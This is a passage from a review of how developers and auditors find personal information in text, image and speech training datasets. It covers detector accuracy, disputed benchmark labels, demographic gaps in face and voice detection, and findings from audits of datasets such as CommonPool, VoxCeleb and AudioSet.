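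Uppala also ranks the types of identifier by Privacy Filter's average F1: emails (0.78), phone numbers (0.76), account numbers (0.59), dates (0.55), addresses (0.49) and personal names (0.40). It is plausible that emails rank first, since their format varies less than that of names. It is less certain that names rank last. In the five datasets for which Uppala lists scores by type, names average 0.57 and addresses 0.52, which would put addresses last. The overall averages may include other datasets, but Uppala does not explain the difference.

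### Disputed labels

All these scores are measured against the benchmark's labels, which are often wrong. When de Bourcy and colleagues read through Privacy Filter's apparent errors on AI4Privacy, they found many names and numbers that it had flagged correctly but nobody had labelled. They had a GPT-5.4 model review such cases. It judged about 10,000 to be missing labels, and human reviewers agreed on all 100 they checked. Excluding the roughly 10,000 cases raised precision from 94.0% to 96.8%.

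This correction could hardly have lowered the score, because the reviewers looked for missing labels only where Privacy Filter had flagged something. They would not have found identifiers that both the benchmark and Privacy Filter had missed, so the reported recall of 98% is probably a little too high. De Bourcy and colleagues also tried to review the labels that Privacy Filter had missed, but the reviewing model's judgments matched people's only 85% of the time, and they left those labels unchanged.

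Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, relabelled two whole benchmarks. They wrote a detailed definition for each of 12 types of identifier and had GPT-5 Mini apply the definitions to every text. On a newer release of AI4Privacy, between 59% and 86% of the positives for credit cards, driver's licences, passports, social security numbers and tax numbers, depending on the type, were labelled in the original version but not in the new one.

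One of the texts reads "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", and this was originally labelled as a passport number, though nothing in the sentence suggests a passport. Hsu and Berlin searched for words that name the type of identifier, such as "passport" or "SSN", in all eight of the benchmark's languages. They found one in 54% of the texts labelled in both versions, but in 0.24% of those labelled only in the original.

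The new labels aren't always better. Hsu and Berlin had two other language models judge a sample of the disagreements, and they chose the new labels in 68% and 72% of cases. In one case where both chose the original label, the text contained a number in the format of Swiss social security numbers, which is good evidence even without a keyword. On the other benchmark, Nemotron-PII, the original and new labels mostly matched. The main change was to label IP addresses inside web addresses separately.

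Training or testing a detector on the original AI4Privacy labels rewards it for marking an unexplained code as a passport number. On the web, most unexplained codes are part numbers and order references, so marking them this way would produce false alarms.

### Recall when false alarms are limited

To avoid rewarding such guesses, Hsu and Berlin set the thresholds on ordinary text, using 100,000 real conversations with ChatGPT from a public collection called WildChat. For each detector and each type of identifier, they chose the lowest threshold at which the detector wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of the conversations, or about 100. They then measured recall on the two benchmarks at that threshold. The table compares results on AI4Privacy for their own small model and a GLiNER2 model trained to find personal information.

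| Identifier | Their model, new labels | Their model, original labels | GLiNER2, new labels | GLiNER2, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 99.9% | 100% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| Phone number | 90.4% | 79.7% | 93.5% | 88.6% |
| Credit card number | 97.6% | 95.5% | 56.8% | 41.6% |
| Passport number | 96.7% | 74.0% | 82.5% | 19.7% |
| Tax number | 85.4% | 39.4% | 39.5% | 11.0% |

The detectors' output is the same under both sets of labels, so GLiNER2's recall on passport numbers falls from 82.5% to 19.7% only because the labellers counted different things. The new labels give an advantage to Hsu and Berlin's own model, because GPT-5 Mini applied the same definitions to that model's training data. Even under the original labels, their model had the highest recall in 9 of 14 comparisons across the two benchmarks.

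When the other detectors were counted as missing an identifier that both sets of labels agreed on, they had usually found it but given it the wrong type. One flagged a German credit card number as a phone number. This would make an auditor's count of card numbers wrong, but a developer who masks everything flagged would still remove the number.

Even at this strict setting, a larger share of flags is wrong when the identifier is rare. By Hsu and Berlin's labels, 0.41% of the WildChat conversations contain a phone number, so about four in five of their model's phone number flags would be correct. The share would be far lower for passport numbers, which are presumably much rarer.

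### Languages and names

Detectors generally do worse outside English, but how much worse is unclear. On synthetic text, De Bourcy and colleagues report an F1 of 0.88 for Privacy Filter in Arabic and 0.90 in Russian. Uppala reports 0.04 for Persian, which uses the Arabic script, and 0.03 for Ukrainian, and advises against using the model for non-Latin scripts.

Uppala's figures come from a benchmark of names in news and encyclopaedic text, where many of the people are presumably public figures. Privacy Filter is designed to ignore public figures, which partly explains its low scores there. Script does not explain the pattern well. Italian scored 0.05 and Portuguese 0.07, while Hindi scored 0.27, above the average for languages in the Latin script. These scores are weak evidence of how many private people's details the model would miss in Persian or Ukrainian.

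Simple synthetic sentences with a clue just before the identifier give a better comparison. On these, de Bourcy and colleagues found recall of 96% in English, 79% in Russian, 74% in Bengali and 72% in both Arabic and Turkish. (Elsewhere they give 86% for what appears to be the same English test, which would narrow the gap.) Hsu and Berlin found a similar gap for numbers. On card, passport, licence and tax numbers that both sets of labels agreed on, GLiNER2's recall was 68% in English, 28% in Hindi and 26% in Telugu. Their own model reached 99% in English but only 77% in Hindi and 67% in Telugu. A developer who runs one of these detectors over a multilingual corpus will therefore protect English speakers better than others, even when the identifier is only a string of digits.

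There may be a similar gap in detection between names within one language. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions, but they give no rates. Yashwant and colleagues chose surnames of varied origin, such as Haddad, Okafor and Lindqvist, but gave the detectors those names in advance. None of the tests described here breaks down its misses by the ethnic origin of names. An auditor can check for a gap with fairly little work by putting names from different groups into the same few hundred sentences and comparing how many the detector finds from each group.

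### People whom context identifies

Recall counts only labelled identifiers, so it leaves out people who can be identified in other ways, such as the falconer at the Dallas airport. A combination of ordinary details can identify someone as surely as a rare job. Suppose a teacher writes on a forum about her depression and mentions that her school has 40 teachers, that she has twins and that she moved from Norway. If one teacher in 50 has twins and one in 200 moved from Norway, and the two are unrelated, the expected number of colleagues who also fit is 39 × 1/50 × 1/200, or about 0.004. Anyone at the school would know who wrote the post, but a detector with perfect recall on names, numbers and addresses would not flag it.

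Adding more types of personal information to a detector's list helps only a little. REDACT's 51 types include cities, job titles and nationalities, but a detector that flagged all of these would flag a large part of the web. It also wouldn't show which combinations identify one person. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that their patterns find only a small proportion of the personal information in a corpus, since much of it has no fixed format.

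The Text Anonymization Benchmark, which Pilán and colleagues released in 2022, came closer to measuring this. It scored both how well a tool protects people and how much useful text it leaves. Vats and colleagues point out that such decisions depend on whether and how a detail needs masking, as well as on its type. But the benchmark covers only English legal texts, and most later tests have gone back to scoring lists of types. In the tests by Uppala and by Vats and colleagues, even the large language models only had to extract personal information from the text. They did not have to judge whether a reader could work out who the person was, as the teacher's post requires.

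## How are faces, bodies and identity documents found in images, and how often are they missed?

A photograph can identify someone through their face, their body, the writing in the picture or the details the camera saved with the file. Auditors use a different tool for each. Most of the research is on face detectors, which do well on large, clear faces, but web images also contain many small, dark and half-hidden faces.

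### How a face detector works

SCRFD, the detector that CommonPool's curators chose, is a neural network that scores thousands of fixed boxes in an image. Guo, Deng and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Sample and Computation Redistribution for Efficient Face Detection*. It works in five steps:

1. The software shrinks the image so that its longer side is 640 pixels.
2. It lays three grids over the image, with points 8, 16 and 32 pixels apart. Each point has two square candidate boxes, which are 16 and 32 pixels wide on the finest grid, 64 and 128 on the middle one, and 256 and 512 on the coarsest. An image of 640 by 480 pixels has 12,600 candidates in all.
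3. The network scores each candidate for how much it looks like a face, and shifts and resizes the box to fit.
4. The software drops every box that scores below the threshold.
5. It removes duplicates. A face usually fits several candidates, so the software keeps the highest-scoring box, drops any other that overlaps it heavily, and repeats this with the boxes that remain. If two people are cheek to cheek, this can remove the box around a real second face.

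The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Testers also use it to decide whether a detector has found a face, and usually require a score of at least 0.5. Suppose a face fills a box 100 pixels square, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 8,000 square pixels and together cover 12,000, so the score is 0.67 and the face counts as found.

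Small faces leave much less room for error. If the face is 16 pixels wide and the box is 6 pixels off, the overlap score is 160/352, or 0.45, and the test records both a miss and a false alarm. That hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know whether the image shows a face, but a developer who blurs the box will leave part of the face visible.

A face detector outputs only a set of boxes. Face recognition needs another network, which turns each cropped face into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists for other faces. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, tested eight recognition systems on pictures of synthetic people. On CCTV-quality images, the systems wrongly matched South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces two to three times as often as average, and European faces almost never. An auditor who used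 recognition to count the distinct people in a dataset would therefore undercount some groups more than others.

### Small faces and strict thresholds

In the comparison by CommonPool's curators, SCRFD missed about one real face in ten and Amazon's Rekognition missed about one in sixteen. These rates depend on how many of the faces are small. The standard benchmark, WIDER FACE, has easy, medium and hard sets, and when images are shrunk to 640 pixels, 79% of the faces in the hard set are under 32 pixels wide and 52% are under 16. The table gives results from Guo and colleagues in average precision, which averages a detector's precision over all levels of recall. A detector would score 100% if it found every face and gave each one a higher confidence score than any false detection.

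| Detector | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRFD, largest version | 96.1% | 94.9% | 85.3% |
| TinaFace | 95.6% | 94.3% | 81.4% |
| RetinaFace, larger version | 94.9% | 91.9% | 64.2% |
| SCRFD, smallest version | 90.6% | 88.1% | 68.5% |
| RetinaFace, smaller version | 87.8% | 81.2% | 47.3% |

The detectors perform similarly on easy faces but very differently on hard ones, so an auditor who compares them on clear portraits will learn little about how well they find faces in crowds.

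Shrinking the image causes many of the misses. A person can easily recognise a face 100 pixels wide in a photograph 4,000 pixels wide, but shrinking the photograph to 640 pixels leaves the face only 16 pixels wide. When Guo and colleagues ran TinaFace on images of up to 1,650 pixels instead of 640, its score on the hard set rose from 81.4% to 93.0%, with about six times the computation.

Allowing fewer false alarms means missing more faces. If at least 98% of its flags had to be correct, TinaFace could find only about 54% of the hard faces at 640 pixels and about 75% at 1,650. A developer who plans to blur faces should usually accept more false alarms than that, because blurring an object mistaken for a face does little harm.

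Geradts's test shows how much a detector's settings can affect how often it misses faces. He made 215,341 images of synthetic people, many of them degraded to look like CCTV stills or video. SCRFD found no face in 14.9% of the images. When he ran a second free detector, YuNet, on those images, the overall failure rate fell to 3.4%. A commercial system failed on 22% of the images at its default minimum face size, and on 3.3% at a smaller one. These failure rates don't measure how many extra false alarms the smaller minimum would cause.

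Even a good detector can fail on one kind of picture. *FairDeFace* (2025) compared five detectors on several face datasets. RetinaFace found almost every face in most of them but only 28% in one called BFW, where another detector, SSD, found almost none. MTCNN, an older detector, found nearly all the faces in every dataset. Geradts notes that BFW consists of small, cropped faces. This may be why detectors that look for a face within a larger scene did badly on it. A developer can check for such failures by looking through a few hundred images from each source in the corpus.

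### Whose faces detectors miss

In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled the faces in 16,256 WIDER FACE images by perceived ethnicity and sex to measure differences between groups. They left out images with the smallest, blurriest and most hidden faces, and matched the difficulty of the test images across groups. They then trained YOLOv5, a common detector, several times, leaving out one group each time.

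Moussi and colleagues trained face-detection models with different groups left out of the training data. The models trained without Asian faces or without Indian faces found about 86% of Black faces and between 89% and 92% of the faces in each other group, so they missed Black faces about 1.3 to 1.8 times as often. The model trained without Black faces found 83.5% of them. Including Black faces in training helped, but most of the gap with other groups remained.

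The exact figures are uncertain because one person did all the labelling by eye, but Moussi and colleagues cite several earlier studies that also found lower detection rates for people with darker skin. Results for sex are less consistent. In their test, the detector missed men slightly more often than women, while the earlier studies differ on which sex detectors miss more often.

Skin tone is hard to separate from lighting. Hong and colleagues compared 400 CommonPool images in which SCRFD found the face with 400 in which it missed a face that Rekognition found. The missed faces were darker on average, but that could mean darker skin, a dim room or both. In WIDER-FAIR, Barack Obama's skin tone looks noticeably different in two photographs because of the lighting. Even people looking closely at portraits have trouble judging skin tone. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in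 the details*, had three people sort faces by the six skin types that dermatologists use, and had to merge two neighbouring types because the three rarely agreed on them.

The missed faces in CommonPool were also smaller and younger, although the ages were only estimated by Rekognition. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, found that models did worse on older people in tests that included face and person detection. Their test set had 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, all of whom gave consent and most of whom described themselves. Everyone in the set was between 18 and 75, so it cannot show how detectors do on children, and detectors may well do worse at both ends of the age range. For a privacy audit, missed children are the more serious problem, since the law often gives their information extra protection.

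### Drawings, statues and posters

A face detector learns the patterns that faces share, such as two eyes above a nose and a mouth, with typical shading around them. Marble busts and cartoons also have these patterns. The detector isn't trained to tell a living person from a likeness unless its training images include likenesses marked as background.

Hong and colleagues manually checked 1,445 images in which Rekognition found a face and SCRFD found none. Of these, 854 showed a human face, 357 showed a drawing or cartoon, and 234 showed no face. Rekognition was therefore wrong on 41% of these images by the auditors' standard, compared with its usual rate of about 14%. The images were probably harder than average, because SCRFD had found no face in them.

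A stricter threshold would not reliably separate drawn faces from photographed ones, because a carefully drawn portrait can score higher than a blurry photograph of a real person. The auditor also has to decide which likenesses count. For example, a poster of a missing child shows a real child, so a developer who blurs faces would want to include it, but someone counting the people who were in front of the camera would not.

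Lafargue and colleagues, who were auditing collections of portraits, list the detection of background faces as a drawback of the tool they used. For a privacy audit, these faces are among the most important to find, because a passer-by is less likely than the subject to have known about the photograph.

### Finding bodies

A face detector cannot find people walking away from the camera. Person detectors work the same way but draw boxes around whole bodies, so they can find these people. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight person detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed in European cities. The table gives the share of pedestrians that three of the detectors missed at different thresholds.

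| Threshold | Cascade R-CNN | CSP | ALFNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (keep every box) | 1.2% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| 0.25 | 5.6% | 25.1% | 34.1% |
| 0.50 | 8.1% | 35.8% | 43.9% |
| 0.75 | 10.8% | 52.2% | 60.6% |

A score threshold of 0.5 means different things for different detectors, so an auditor who switches detectors has to choose the threshold again. ALFNet did put boxes around most of the pedestrians it missed at 0.5, but those boxes scored below the threshold.

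Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that hiding a person's legs increased misses more than hiding the head. Person detectors can therefore help find people who have turned away, but the result also suggests that detectors trained on pedestrians may do poorly on a picture cropped at the shoulders, so an auditor should run a face detector as well. Person detectors also perform worse for some demographic groups. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults and were less precise for people with darker skin in low light.

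### Recognising someone whose face is hidden

Auditors need to find bodies because a hidden face does not make a person anonymous. *Faceless Person Recognition; Privacy Implications in Social Media* (Oh, Benenson and colleagues, 2016) tested this on Flickr photographs. The system had about ten labelled photographs of each person and had to identify them in other pictures using the head, the body and the surroundings.

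When the other pictures came from the same event, the system named 86.4% of people correctly with heads visible and 71.3% with every head blacked out. When they came from a different day, blacking out heads lowered accuracy from 51.1% to 23.9%. Much of the system's success at the same event presumably came from clothes, which people change between days. Still, 23.9% was about 12 times as good as guessing, with roughly 600 people to choose from.

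Blurring people's heads protected them less than blacking them out. In an earlier stage of the study, with pictures from different days, a simpler version of the system recognised 28.8% of people with blurred heads and 14.7% of those with blacked-out heads. A blur leaves some information in the pixels, and a network trained on blurred faces can learn to use it. *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016) reports that such networks identified faces blurred with YouTube's tool more than half the time from a set of 40 people, compared with 2.5% for random guessing.

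In all these tests, the searcher already has labelled pictures of a fairly small group of people. Finding a stranger among billions is much harder, but an ex-husband, an employer or the police may well have a short list and some photographs.

Newer systems can also use more of the body. *MIRAGE* (2026), a paper on protecting bystanders from camera glasses, lists clothing, body shape, silhouette, posture and gait as features that systems use to recognise people without seeing their faces. In the test in *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (2024), where many people had partly covered faces, matching whole bodies worked better than matching faces, and combining the two was slightly worse than using the body alone.

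Some tattoos and birthmarks are close to unique, and Xiang and colleagues warn that such marks can identify people even after their faces are blurred. A uniform can narrow the possibilities to one school or ambulance crew, and anyone who knows the crew may then recognize a member by a forearm tattoo.

The setting of a photograph can reveal where someone lives, through clues such as street layout and architecture that face and person detectors do not flag. According to *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, used such clues to place 99% of users' photographs in the right metropolitan area, with a typical error of 5.5 kilometres. For photographs of people at private homes, the typical error was 1.1 kilometres when the model could search the web and zoom in. In a village, that may be nearly enough to identify the home.

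### Identity documents and other writing

Auditors look for passports and CVs by running optical character recognition on the images and searching the extracted text with the patterns, name detectors and keywords described earlier. They then check the flagged images by eye.

Hong and colleagues used this approach on CommonPool. They tested several free character recognition tools on random images from the dataset, because published comparisons mostly use clean documents, and chose PaddleOCR. They then ran Presidio on both the captions and the extracted text of 12.8 million items. The table shows how many items Presidio flagged, although many of the flags were wrong.

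| Type | Flagged in captions | Flagged in text from images |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 1.3 million | 3.3 million |
| Address | 370,000 | 1.4 million |
| Email address | 16,000 | 3,000 |
| Government ID | 4,100 | 2,800 |
| IP address | 494 | 22 |

An audit of the captions alone would have missed most of the flagged names and addresses, but it would have caught most of the flagged email and IP addresses. One possible reason is that email and IP addresses are found by matching patterns that need every symbol to be right. An email address whose @ has been misread as an "a" won't match, whereas a name with one wrong letter still looks like a name.

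Card numbers are even easier to miss, because the Luhn checksum rejects any number with a single wrong digit. If a character recognition tool reads each digit correctly 99% of the time, it will read all sixteen correctly only 85% of the time, and a detector that requires a valid checksum will miss nearly all the rest. For text taken from images, it is therefore safer to review numbers that fail the checksum if a word such as "Visa" or "expires" appears nearby.

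Manual review removes most of what the software flags. Hong and colleagues searched the extracted text for words such as "resume", "cv" and "cover letter", and excluded items with filler text such as "lorem ipsum". Of the 3,634 matching images they could download, 805 were legible CVs or cover letters that did not obviously describe an invented person. The other 78% included templates and images that were not CVs. Manual review limits the size of an audit. It also requires someone to look at strangers' documents, so Hong and colleagues kept the images on a secure server.

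The search has gaps that a reviewer cannot fix. Hong and colleagues searched mainly in English, so they would miss many CVs in other languages. A photograph of a passport at an angle may have no readable text. The face detector might still find the small portrait on the passport, but would record it only as a face.

### Names and coordinates in camera metadata

Cameras and phones save information inside each image file in a standard format called Exif. It can include the time, the camera model, the owner's name, and the latitude and longitude. These fields are not visible in the picture, and many people who upload photographs do not know they are there, but anyone with the file can read them.

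CommonPool's download tool copies the Exif fields of every image into the user's dataset. In the sample that Hong and colleagues downloaded, about 102,000 images had a non-empty location field. They extracted the field again for 5,000 of these and found precise coordinates in 28.6%. About 6% of the images with precise coordinates also had someone's full name in another field. At those rates, about 29,000 of the downloaded images (roughly 0.3%) had precise coordinates, and about 1,700 of those also had a full name.

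The names were mostly in fields for the camera's owner and the artist. Some belonged to companies or photography studios, so a count of filled fields would overstate the number of people. The name is also usually the photographer's, and the photographer may not appear in the picture. But if the picture shows a child in a garden, the camera's owner is quite likely a parent, and the coordinates are quite likely those of the child's home.

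Personal information in an image file's metadata is the easiest to find, because the software only has to read a labelled field. A developer can also delete these fields without changing the picture. An image model trained only on pixels and captions never receives them, so the main risk comes from people who have a copy of the dataset.

### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input, so an auditor can ask it whether a picture reveals anything private. In principle, it could tell a statue from a person, detect a name badge, or link a blurred face to a caption that identifies the person as a town's only baker.

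*Multi-PA* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark that covers 26 categories of personal privacy. In one task, a model has to say whether an image contains sensitive content. Half of the images do, so a model's precision will be much higher on this test than on web data, where private images are rarer.

The auditor also has to tell the model who will have the data and for what purpose, because whether an image counts as private can depend on both. Zhang and colleagues point out that it may be acceptable for a doctor to have a model analyse a patient's scan, but not for an insurance company. Two auditors who describe the recipient and purpose differently may therefore get different counts from the same images.

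The other difficulty is computing time. The largest version of SCRFD takes 11.7 milliseconds per image on an ordinary graphics card, so one card could scan 12.8 billion images in just under five years, and a thousand cards could do it in two days. At one second per image, a vision-language model would take about 400 years on one machine and five months on a thousand. Most auditors will be able to use one only on a sample or on images that a faster detector has flagged. A random sample is better for finding what the faster detectors miss, such as a tattoo or a recognisable front door.

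## How are voices and spoken identifiers found in audio, and what have audits of speech datasets shown?

A recording can identify a speaker by voice, whatever they say, and their words can identify anyone they mention. Suppose a podcast guest says, "My sister Maren Tveit has moved to 14 Harbour Lane." People who know the guest will recognise his voice even though he hasn't given his name, and everyone who hears the recording learns his sister's name and address, although she never speaks. An auditor needs separate tools to find the guest and his sister, and researchers have tested the tools for voices much more thoroughly than those for spoken identifiers.

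### Finding speech and separating speakers

Searches for voices and for spoken identifiers usually begin with voice activity detection, which marks the parts of a recording that contain speech. Later steps can then save computing time by skipping music and silence, but they also skip any speech the detector missed.

Voice activity detection can also find speech that a transcriber missed. *RedactOR* (2025) describes a system for medical recordings that runs it on gaps in the transcript. In a worked example, two of three gaps contain a voice. A language model then uses the surrounding words to classify one of the two as probably containing personal information, and the system mutes it.

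The next step is diarisation, working out who spoke when. The software typically cuts the speech into short pieces and groups those that sound alike. It produces a timeline with labels such as "speaker 1" and "speaker 2", so an auditor who wants names has to find them elsewhere, such as in the host's introduction or the episode description.

Podcast datasets can contain hundreds of thousands of people. *SPARC* (2026) draws on SPoRC, a collection of over 1.1 million English podcast episodes. Diarisation software, which separates speakers, identified 386,000 hosts and 535,000 guests in a portion lasting more than 220,000 hours. These figures include some software errors, and one person may be counted as both a host and a guest.

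### Matching voices

To find out whether the same person speaks in several recordings, an auditor compares speaker embeddings. A neural network turns each clip, whatever its length, into a list of numbers of fixed length. (People often call this a voiceprint, a term that also appears in Illinois privacy law.) As Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of Speaker Modeling and Its Applications*, explain, the most common way to compare two lists *a* and *b* is cosine similarity:

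similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies the vectors' lengths, and dividing by it makes the similarity depend only on their directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would treat the first pair as the same speaker and the second pair as different speakers.

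Researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of same-speaker pairs the software misses equals the share of different-speaker pairs it wrongly matches. At an equal error rate of 1%, the software would miss 10 of 1,000 same-speaker pairs and wrongly match 100 of 10,000 different-speaker pairs.

Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *ReDimNet2+*, report an equal error rate of 0.35% on four-second clips from VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrities' speech from YouTube. That is very low, but the test is narrow. It uses 40 speakers, most of them American men and all with names beginning with E, according to Rusti, Pnacek(ova) and colleagues (2023) in *Benchmark Dataset Dynamics, Bias and Privacy Challenges in Voice Biometrics Research*.

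Results are much worse on more varied recordings. *OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested 18 publicly available systems in 11 kinds of conditions, and the best had an average equal error rate of 9.96%. The table gives averages over all 18 systems.

| Recordings | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| VoxCeleb, 3-second clips | 4.7% |
| VoxCeleb, half-second clips | 31.2% |
| Chinese web speech, 3-second clips | 15.6% |
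| Chinese web speech, half-second clips | 36.1% |
| AliMeeting (meetings), light overlap between speakers | 4.8% |
| AliMeeting, heavy overlap | 17.6% |
| CHiME-6 (dinner parties), heavy overlap | 30.0% |
| Varied accents and dialects | 24.8% |
| One speaker in different genres, such as interviews and drama | 27.4% |

A few weak systems raise these averages, but even the strongest had error rates of 20–22% on accents and 26–27% on changes of genre. The half-second results suggest that diarisation will often attribute a brief "yes" or "exactly" to the wrong person.

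Errors may also differ by sex. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports equal error rates of 8.8% for women and 0.4% for men in a test on audiobook recordings. The test had only 40 speakers, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but an auditor should check for such a gap before reporting how many women and men a dataset contains.

Even a very low error rate produces many false matches in a large collection, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of clips. A dataset of 1,000 speakers with ten clips each has 45,000 same-speaker pairs and 49,950,000 different-speaker pairs. At an equal error rate of 0.35%, the software would find about 44,800 of the true matches and about 174,800 false ones, so only about one match in five would be correct. An auditor who treated every chain of matched clips as one speaker might conclude that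 the dataset had only a handful of speakers.

A much stricter threshold helps, as does looking only at each clip's closest matches. When Borodin and colleagues ranked matches this way, their best model had a precision of 74% on a large set of YouTube clips, many with poor sound quality. Re-ranking the results raised this to 77%. That is accurate enough to help find a particular person's recordings for a removal request, provided someone listens to the results before deleting anything.

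### Finding names and numbers that people say

To find spoken identifiers, an auditor transcribes the speech and runs a text detector on the transcript. Errors from the two steps compound. If the transcriber gets 85% of surnames right and the detector catches 90% of those, the auditor finds about 77% of the surnames (0.85 × 0.90). If voice activity detection had already missed 5% of the speech, the share would fall to about 73%.

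This calculation counts a name as found only if the transcriber spelt it correctly. If the transcriber writes "Marin Tate" for "Maren Tveit", a detector may still recognise it as a name, allowing a developer who wants to mute every name to mute the right part of the audio. But a search of the transcripts for "Tveit" to answer a removal request will miss it.

Numbers and email addresses are easier to miss in transcripts than other text, as they are in text read from images. For example, if a transcriber writes an email address as "maren dot tveit at example dot org", a pattern that looks for an @ will miss it.

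Transcription systems are usually judged by their word error rate, which is a poor guide to how well they handle names. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compares dictation systems on English scripts and finds that all of them get names right less often than other words. The largest gap, 9.7 percentage points, was the only one that remained clear after correcting for the number of comparisons. Names made up 183 of the 10,776 words, so this gap added only about 0.2 points to the system's overall error rate. Much of the difference came from whispered messages and recordings with a fan running, and no system had a clear gap in quiet conditions.

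Trinh, He and Whitehill (2025), in *Improving Speech Recognition of Named Entities in Classroom Speech with LLM Revision*, report that error rates also remain high for names and specialist terms in lectures. Having a language model revise the transcripts, using the context and the sound of the words, cut errors on these terms by up to 30%. *OSynth* (2026), a benchmark of meetings, attributes about two thirds of one transcription system's errors to names, numbers and technical terms. Giving the system background information about the workplace helped with names but did little for numbers. The developer of a podcast corpus could try giving the system episode descriptions, which often name the guests.

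*Toward Complete Speaker Anonymization* (Kacprzak, Thebaud and Dehak, 2026) is the most direct recent test of the whole chain, from speech recognition to detection. It evaluates five detectors trained to find people, places, dates, times, email addresses and family relations in short spoken requests, using both correct transcripts and a speech recogniser's output. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall.

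| Detector | Correct transcripts | Speech recogniser's output |
|---|---|---|
| spaCy | 87% | 55% |
| NVIDIA GLiNER PII | 87% | 54% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 88% | 51% |
| GLiNER Small | 83% | 51% |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 84% | 48% |

All five lost about a third or more of their score. The test was harsh because the recogniser worked on live speech in blocks of at most 1.3 seconds and got 24% of words wrong. An auditor can transcribe whole recordings and should do better. The scoring also required exact matches. A more lenient score fell less, to between 63% and 69%.

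Even on written dialogues with no speech recognition errors, the highest-scoring detector, GLiNER Small, found only 59% of the identifiers. Kacprzak and colleagues had trained it on short requests, so a change in the kind of conversation may reduce detection as much as misheard words do.

Once a detector has flagged a name in the transcript, the developer still has to find it in the audio. *EgoEMS* (2025), a dataset of emergency medical work, recorded the time of each word during transcription and covered names and locations with beeps or silence. These times can be slightly wrong, so *RedactOR* allows a margin of 300 milliseconds, without which a listener might still hear the start of a name.

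### What audits of speech datasets have found

*Sound Check* (Agnew, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest audit. It identified 175 datasets of speech, music and other sounds in recent research papers and examined nine closely. YouTube was the most common source. Many datasets included metadata that someone could use to work out speakers' names, and the original YouTube videos often also revealed faces and locations. The auditors estimate that the datasets contain the voiceprints of tens of thousands of people.

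The auditors also listened to samples from AudioSet, a list of links to two million ten-second YouTube clips, and found videos of children talking to the camera. Many of the clips were over a decade old and had fewer than 1,000 views, so few people would have come across them on YouTube. Researchers around the world now download them as training data.

Agnew and colleagues searched the transcripts for profanity and words about identity, such as "woman" and "Muslim". Their findings on privacy are descriptive, and they do not report how many names, addresses or phone numbers people speak aloud in these datasets. They also left the two largest speech datasets they had identified out of their close examination. These were VoxPopuli, with 400,000 hours from the European Parliament, mostly without transcripts, and a Spotify collection of 100,000 hours of podcasts that is no longer public. Together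 they make up 87% of the speech identified, and the podcasts are probably where private people say the most about themselves.

Rusti and colleagues studied speaker recognition datasets using 671 papers from 2012 to 2021. VoxCeleb1 accounted for more than half of all uses of evaluation datasets in 2020 and 2021. VoxCeleb1 and its successor, VoxCeleb2, together contain about 1.3 million clips of 7,363 people.

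The University of Oxford group that made VoxCeleb started with a list of celebrities and downloaded YouTube videos of them. Software tracked the faces, worked out which one was speaking, and used face recognition to confirm who it was. The dataset therefore links each voice to a name and a face. The group did not ask the speakers for consent, and at first justified this by describing the videos as "open-source" media. It later added a privacy notice that relies on a research exemption in UK law, and removed the public download link.

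Callers in Switchboard and Mixer, two older collections of phone calls, knew that researchers were recording them and were paid to take part. The organisers asked them not to reveal personal information, but also suggested topics such as politics and religion, and some Mixer interviews covered family and personal history. Mixer's records also include callers' year of birth, occupation, ethnicity, height, weight and whether they smoked. Rusti and colleagues know of no effort to remove personal information from the calls. They had access only to public documentation, not the recordings, so they could not check how many callers had revealed something sensitive.

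The evidence on speech is much thinner than on text or images. Auditors of CommonPool estimated how many captions contained a name or an address, but none of these speech audits gives a comparable figure. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024) is another large audit, but it concentrates on licences, terms of use and sources.

Large file sizes make audio datasets harder to audit. Agnew and colleagues report that AudioSet takes up nearly 2.5 terabytes and contains about 52 million spoken words, while C4, a text corpus, has 153 billion words in less than a third of the space. AudioSet therefore needs roughly 10,000 times as much storage per word, partly because many of its clips contain little or no speech. Developers can still estimate how many identifiers their software misses by having people listen to a random sample of the corpus, note every identifier,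 and check how many the software found.

### What a voice reveals about its speaker

A person's voice may reveal something about them even when they say nothing personal. In *HearSay Benchmark*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) played 22,064 clips to 13 AI models that accept audio and asked about eight traits of the speakers. They took the correct answers from biographies, public records and existing datasets. The table shows how often the models were right, with refusals counted as wrong.

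| Trait | Average, open models | Average, closed models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 93% | 66% | 96% |
| Health | 43% | 40% | 50% |
| Age | 31% | 20% | 50% |
| Social stratum | 27% | 25% | 47% |
| Accent | 26% | 28% | 54% |
| Income | 26% | 17% | 61% |
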